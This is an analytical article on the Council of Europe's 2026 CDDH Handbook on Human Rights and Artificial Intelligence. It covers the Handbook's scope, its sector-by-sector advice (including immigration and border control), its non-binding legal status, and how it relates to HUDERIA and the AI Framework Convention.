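The drafting group had a one-sentence mandate and produced the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2026), which has 222 numbered paragraphs and 432 footnotes. The Handbook is non-binding guidance, but most of it describes treaties and judgments that bind governments, so an official who disregards it may still break the law it describes.

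### How the group settled the scope

At its first meeting, in September 2024, the group decided to base the Handbook on the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Social Charter and the Framework Convention. It also decided to write for government officials and policymakers, and to go through the public sector area by area. It left open whether to cover private companies, national security, defence and the environment.

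The three treaties differ in which states they bind. The Convention binds all 46 members. According to the printed edition of the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Switzerland are not parties to either version of the Charter. The Framework Convention was not yet in force in October 2026. A Swiss official can therefore treat the Handbook's passages on the Convention as law, but has to read those on the other two treaties as advice.

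The group covered private companies in a section of 27 paragraphs, focusing on the state's obligations. Neither the Convention nor the Charter imposes duties directly on a business unless it carries out a public function. If a company's AI system harms someone, that person cannot take the company to the Court, but may be able to complain that the state failed to regulate the company. The CDDH suggests that biased algorithms and opaque decision-making could lead to such complaints.

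The final text states that companies "may be entitled" to Convention protection in some contexts, including for their intellectual property, rather than adopting the British view that businesses have no rights of their own. A government that wants a company to disclose how its system works may therefore have to weigh the public's interest against the company's trade secrets.

The section is inconsistent about whether states must legislate to make companies carry out human rights due diligence, the checks by which a company finds and deals with the harm it might cause. In paragraph 65, the CDDH writes that states have an obligation to protect people through mandatory due diligence. In paragraph 85, it restates a 2016 recommendation of the Committee of Ministers that states should encourage due diligence or, where appropriate, require it. The recommendation is probably the safer guide for officials,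 because the CDDH cites no judgment to support the obligation in paragraph 65.

National security is in the Handbook too, as part of the section on law enforcement, which covers intelligence services and counterterrorism. This is one of the places where the Handbook goes further than the AI treaty, which exempts national security activities on certain conditions. The Convention has no such exemption. National security can justify interfering with someone's privacy, but the Court still examines whether the interference was lawful and necessary. The CDDH could therefore set out the Court's case law on secret surveillance, including six minimum safeguards for intercepting communications in criminal investigations. The law must specify:

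- the offences that can justify interception;
- the categories of people affected;
- the time limits;
- how the authorities handle the data;
- the precautions for sharing the data;
- when the authorities must erase the data.

The Handbook excludes national defence and notes in a footnote that the Council of Europe's Statute places it outside the organisation's scope, so the group had little to decide on this point.

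The environment has no section either, and environmental judgments appear only as precedents in the business section. For instance, the Court has required states to study the effects of a hazardous industrial activity before allowing it and to inform the public of the risks. The CDDH applies the same reasoning to public decisions about AI businesses but does not discuss the energy or water that AI systems use.

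### What is in the Handbook

After a short introduction, the Handbook explains the technical concepts. The CDDH took its definition of an AI system from the Framework Convention: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people.

At least one of the cases that the CDDH presents as examples of AI may not involve it. The case concerns the automated calculation of Universal Credit, a British welfare payment, by a system that appears to have applied fixed rules to claimants' monthly earnings. It is still instructive because the judges rejected the government's defence that redesigning the system would be too onerous.

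The CDDH also separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency is openness about how an organisation builds, tests and runs a system. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a particular output. Interpretability is how far people can follow the system's internal workings. The distinction matters because a person who has lost a benefit needs reasons for that decision more than a general description of the software.

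The part on general principles contains the test that recurs throughout the book. The Convention allows states to restrict some rights, including privacy and free expression, if the restriction passes three steps:

1. It has a basis in domestic law that people can find and understand, and that lets them foresee how it might affect them.
2. It pursues a legitimate aim, such as public safety.
3. It is necessary in a democratic society, which means that it answers a pressing social need, is proportionate and uses the least restrictive means.

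The CDDH then identifies three problems that come up in every sector: discrimination, loss of privacy, and the difficulty of challenging a decision that no one can explain. Discrimination can be hard to detect because a system can use harmless-looking data as a proxy. A postcode, for example, may stand in for ethnicity.

The rest of the Handbook covers eight sectors. Most of these sections begin with a list of AI uses, go through the rights at stake and end with further reading.

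| Sector | Paragraphs | One thing the CDDH advises |
|---|---|---|
| Administration of justice | 21 | The parties should know what role an AI system plays in their case |
| Law enforcement and public security | 18 | Facial recognition needs clear rules, independent scrutiny and effective remedies |
| Immigration and border control | 13 | A person should check automated results before anyone treats a traveller as a suspect |
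| Democratic processes | 24 | Voters should know when they are dealing with an AI system |
| Health care | 11 | Patients should learn enough about the use of AI to give informed consent |
| Social services and welfare | 13 | Authorities should investigate alleged discrimination effectively and independently |
| Education | 18 | Teachers and parents must be able to override a system's recommendations about a child |
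| Labour and employment | 17 | Employers must justify surveillance as necessary and proportionate |

The quality of the work is uneven. The section on law enforcement covers the right to an effective remedy in a single sentence, stating that AI raises concerns about it. In the section on education, the CDDH advises states to ban the profiling of children, except when it is in a child's best interests or serves an overriding public interest. It then rules out profiling young people and adults in education without any exception, so adults would get stricter protection than children, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

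In the introduction, the CDDH also promises good practices from member states, which the group had sought with its questionnaire, but it provides few. The reading list on justice includes a Spanish policy and British guidance for judges, but the most detailed national examples are failures. In one, a court in The Hague found that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, did not meet the Convention's requirements of necessity and proportionality.

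### How the immigration section works

According to the CDDH, governments use AI mostly before people travel and when they arrive, and much less when they return people. It lists four groups of uses:

- identity checks by fingerprint, iris or face, including for asylum seekers without documents;
- forecasting, early warning and risk assessment;
- surveillance of borders, refugee camps and migrant accommodation with cameras and drones;
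- help with decisions, such as recognising an asylum seeker's dialect, analysing their phone or summarising their file.

The Convention gives no one a right to enter or settle in a country, so the legal starting point favours the state. But the Convention protects foreigners who are on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction. It also prevents a state from sending people to a country where they would face torture or inhuman treatment.

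Most of the privacy judgments that the CDDH cites here are about police records. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Court ruled against keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people suspected but not convicted of a crime. The CDDH cites this judgment to warn against the blanket retention of biometric data at borders. *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011) concerned a database that tracked an activist's journeys by train and plane, and *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019) concerned police records on a lifelong campaigner. The CDDH concludes from these and similar cases that border systems need time limits for keeping data, special protection for information such as political views, and a real possibility of having data deleted or corrected.

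This reasoning by analogy seems sound. The harm in the police cases came from officials keeping and using information without proper limits, and an AI system makes it easier to do the same to far more people. But the CDDH acknowledges that the Court had not yet directly addressed AI, so a government could still argue that a border system is different.

On discrimination, the CDDH relies more on technical evidence, citing studies in which facial recognition made more mistakes with women's faces, particularly those of darker-skinned women. After such a mistake at a border, a person can be refused entry or removed to a country where they are in danger.

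Remedies are the hardest part. The Court held in *Maaouia v. France* (2000) that the Convention's right to a fair trial does not cover decisions on entry, residence or removal, so migrants challenging these decisions have to rely on the right to an effective remedy, which applies only where another Convention right is at stake. In removal cases, the Court has required states to give people enough information to use the available procedures and support their claims. The CDDH infers from this that the authorities must also be open about their use of AI.

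Suppose dialect-recognition software casts doubt on where an asylum seeker says they come from. An official who followed the Handbook would check whether the law allows the software, whether its use is proportionate, and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others. The official would also make their own assessment, since a score can sway a caseworker who is supposed to decide independently, and would tell the applicant enough about the software to contest the result. This is sensible advice, though much of it would apply to any unreliable evidence.

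In this section, the CDDH lists the ban on collective expulsion among the relevant rights but never applies it to any of the AI uses. It also does not advise against any of those uses, though its section on law enforcement mentions explicit prohibitions as a possible way to prevent discrimination.

The Handbook also came at an awkward time for advice based on the Court's migration judgments. In May 2025, nine member states had issued an open letter about migration and the Convention, initiated by the Danish and Italian prime ministers. According to the Council of Europe's report of the November 2025 plenary, where the CDDH adopted the Handbook, Denmark's ambassador addressed the committee on the subject. The delegations reaffirmed the Court's independence and authority. The Council of Europe was planning a political declaration for May 2026 and expected to ask the CDDH to help prepare it.

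### What force the Handbook has

The CDDH adopted the Handbook at its 103rd meeting, on 24–27 November 2025, and sent it to the Committee of Ministers for information only. The Handbook creates no new obligations, and no one can bring a case against a government for ignoring it.

The advice draws on sources with very different legal weight. Some of it restates judgments of the Court, and some comes from the European Committee of Social Rights, whose reading of the Charter is authoritative but not legally binding. The advice that states should prohibit and punish deceptive political deepfakes comes from a declaration by the Venice Commission, an advisory body. The CDDH often uses "must" and "should" without a clear pattern, so officials have to read the footnotes to learn whether something is an obligation.

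Non-binding texts can gain influence if the Court relies on them. The CDDH notes that the Court has given particular weight to the Venice Commission's code of good practice on elections. The Handbook could gain influence in the same way, but this is less likely because much of it summarises the Court's own judgments, and the Court does not need a summary of them.

The Handbook came out in print in April 2026, and there is a French edition. The Secretariat had also promised an easier-to-navigate online version. Malta's parliamentary ombudsman, who handles complaints about public administration, announced the publication on 15 April in *Council of Europe publishes manual on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2026). Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists the Handbook in a database as a guideline in force. The announcement and the listing show that people noticed the Handbook, but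 not that any ministry changed a system because of it.

### Does it add anything to the treaty and HUDERIA?

When the CDDH finished its work, the Council of Europe already had HUDERIA, a practical method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024), public bodies and companies can use it at any stage of a system's life, and the assessment leads to a plan for reducing or removing the risks.

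HUDERIA is not binding either. In a footnote, the CDDH explains that it is neither an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention nor a means of implementing it. States can use it in whole, in part or not at all, as long as they meet the treaty's own requirements for assessing risk.

On its website, the Council of Europe calls its *Handbook on Human Rights and AI* a "crucial resource" with "clear, actionable information". "Clear" is mostly fair, but "actionable" is less so, because the Handbook has no checklist, assessment template or procedure for deciding whether to buy or switch off a system. The CDDH refers readers in all eight sectors to HUDERIA for identifying and reducing risks.

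The final text covers more sectors and cites more case law than the February 2025 draft. But the Conference of INGOs' doubt that governments would learn anything new is still partly justified, because a government lawyer who works on the Convention every day will already know most of the judgments.

The better argument for the Handbook is that most officials who buy or run AI systems are not human rights lawyers. HUDERIA gives them a procedure, and the Handbook sets out the rights and judgments to consider when they follow it. The CDDH claims only that the Handbook "may provide useful supplementary information" to people using HUDERIA. It also stresses that the Convention and the Charter apply in areas the AI treaty does not cover, and in states that have not joined the treaty. This is a substantial advantage, because a handbook about the treaty alone would have described rules that were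 not yet in force.

The group also addressed the earlier concern about duplication. It took account of proposals from other Council of Europe bodies working on AI before it adopted the draft, according to the Council's report of the group's last meeting, in October 2025.

The Handbook will become outdated, however. Most of the systems it lists recognise, score, predict, summarise or answer questions. It does not discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which make it harder to tell who made a decision.

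### What the CDDH did next

The CDDH decided in November 2025 that CDDH-IA had fulfilled its terms of reference. But it kept its group on impunity for serious human rights violations in place in case the Ministers wanted further work, because that group's mandate provided for this. The Secretariat or a new group would now presumably handle any revision of the Handbook.

Tim Kolk, the group's vice-chair, also followed human rights and AI on the CDDH's behalf as its thematic rapporteur. He asked the plenary whether it still needed the post now that the Handbook was finished. The meeting report does not record an answer.

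At the same meeting, the CDDH adopted comments on the Parliamentary Assembly's Recommendation 2300, on AI and migration. These comments may have contributed more directly to a decision by the Ministers than the Handbook's section on immigration did, because the Ministers had to reply to the Assembly.

In January 2026, the CDNET, the new steering committee for digital technologies, took over the lead on AI. It held its first plenary in Strasbourg on 15–17 April, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). The Handbook appeared in print the same month.

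The CDDH set up a drafting group, CDDH-TE, to write two reports closely related to its main work on the Convention. One is on how the European Court of Human Rights uses new technologies, and the other is on new trends in the cases that reach the Court. Both are due by 31 December 2027. The Council of Europe pays the expenses of experts from ten states, of which only Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom regularly took part in CDDH-IA.
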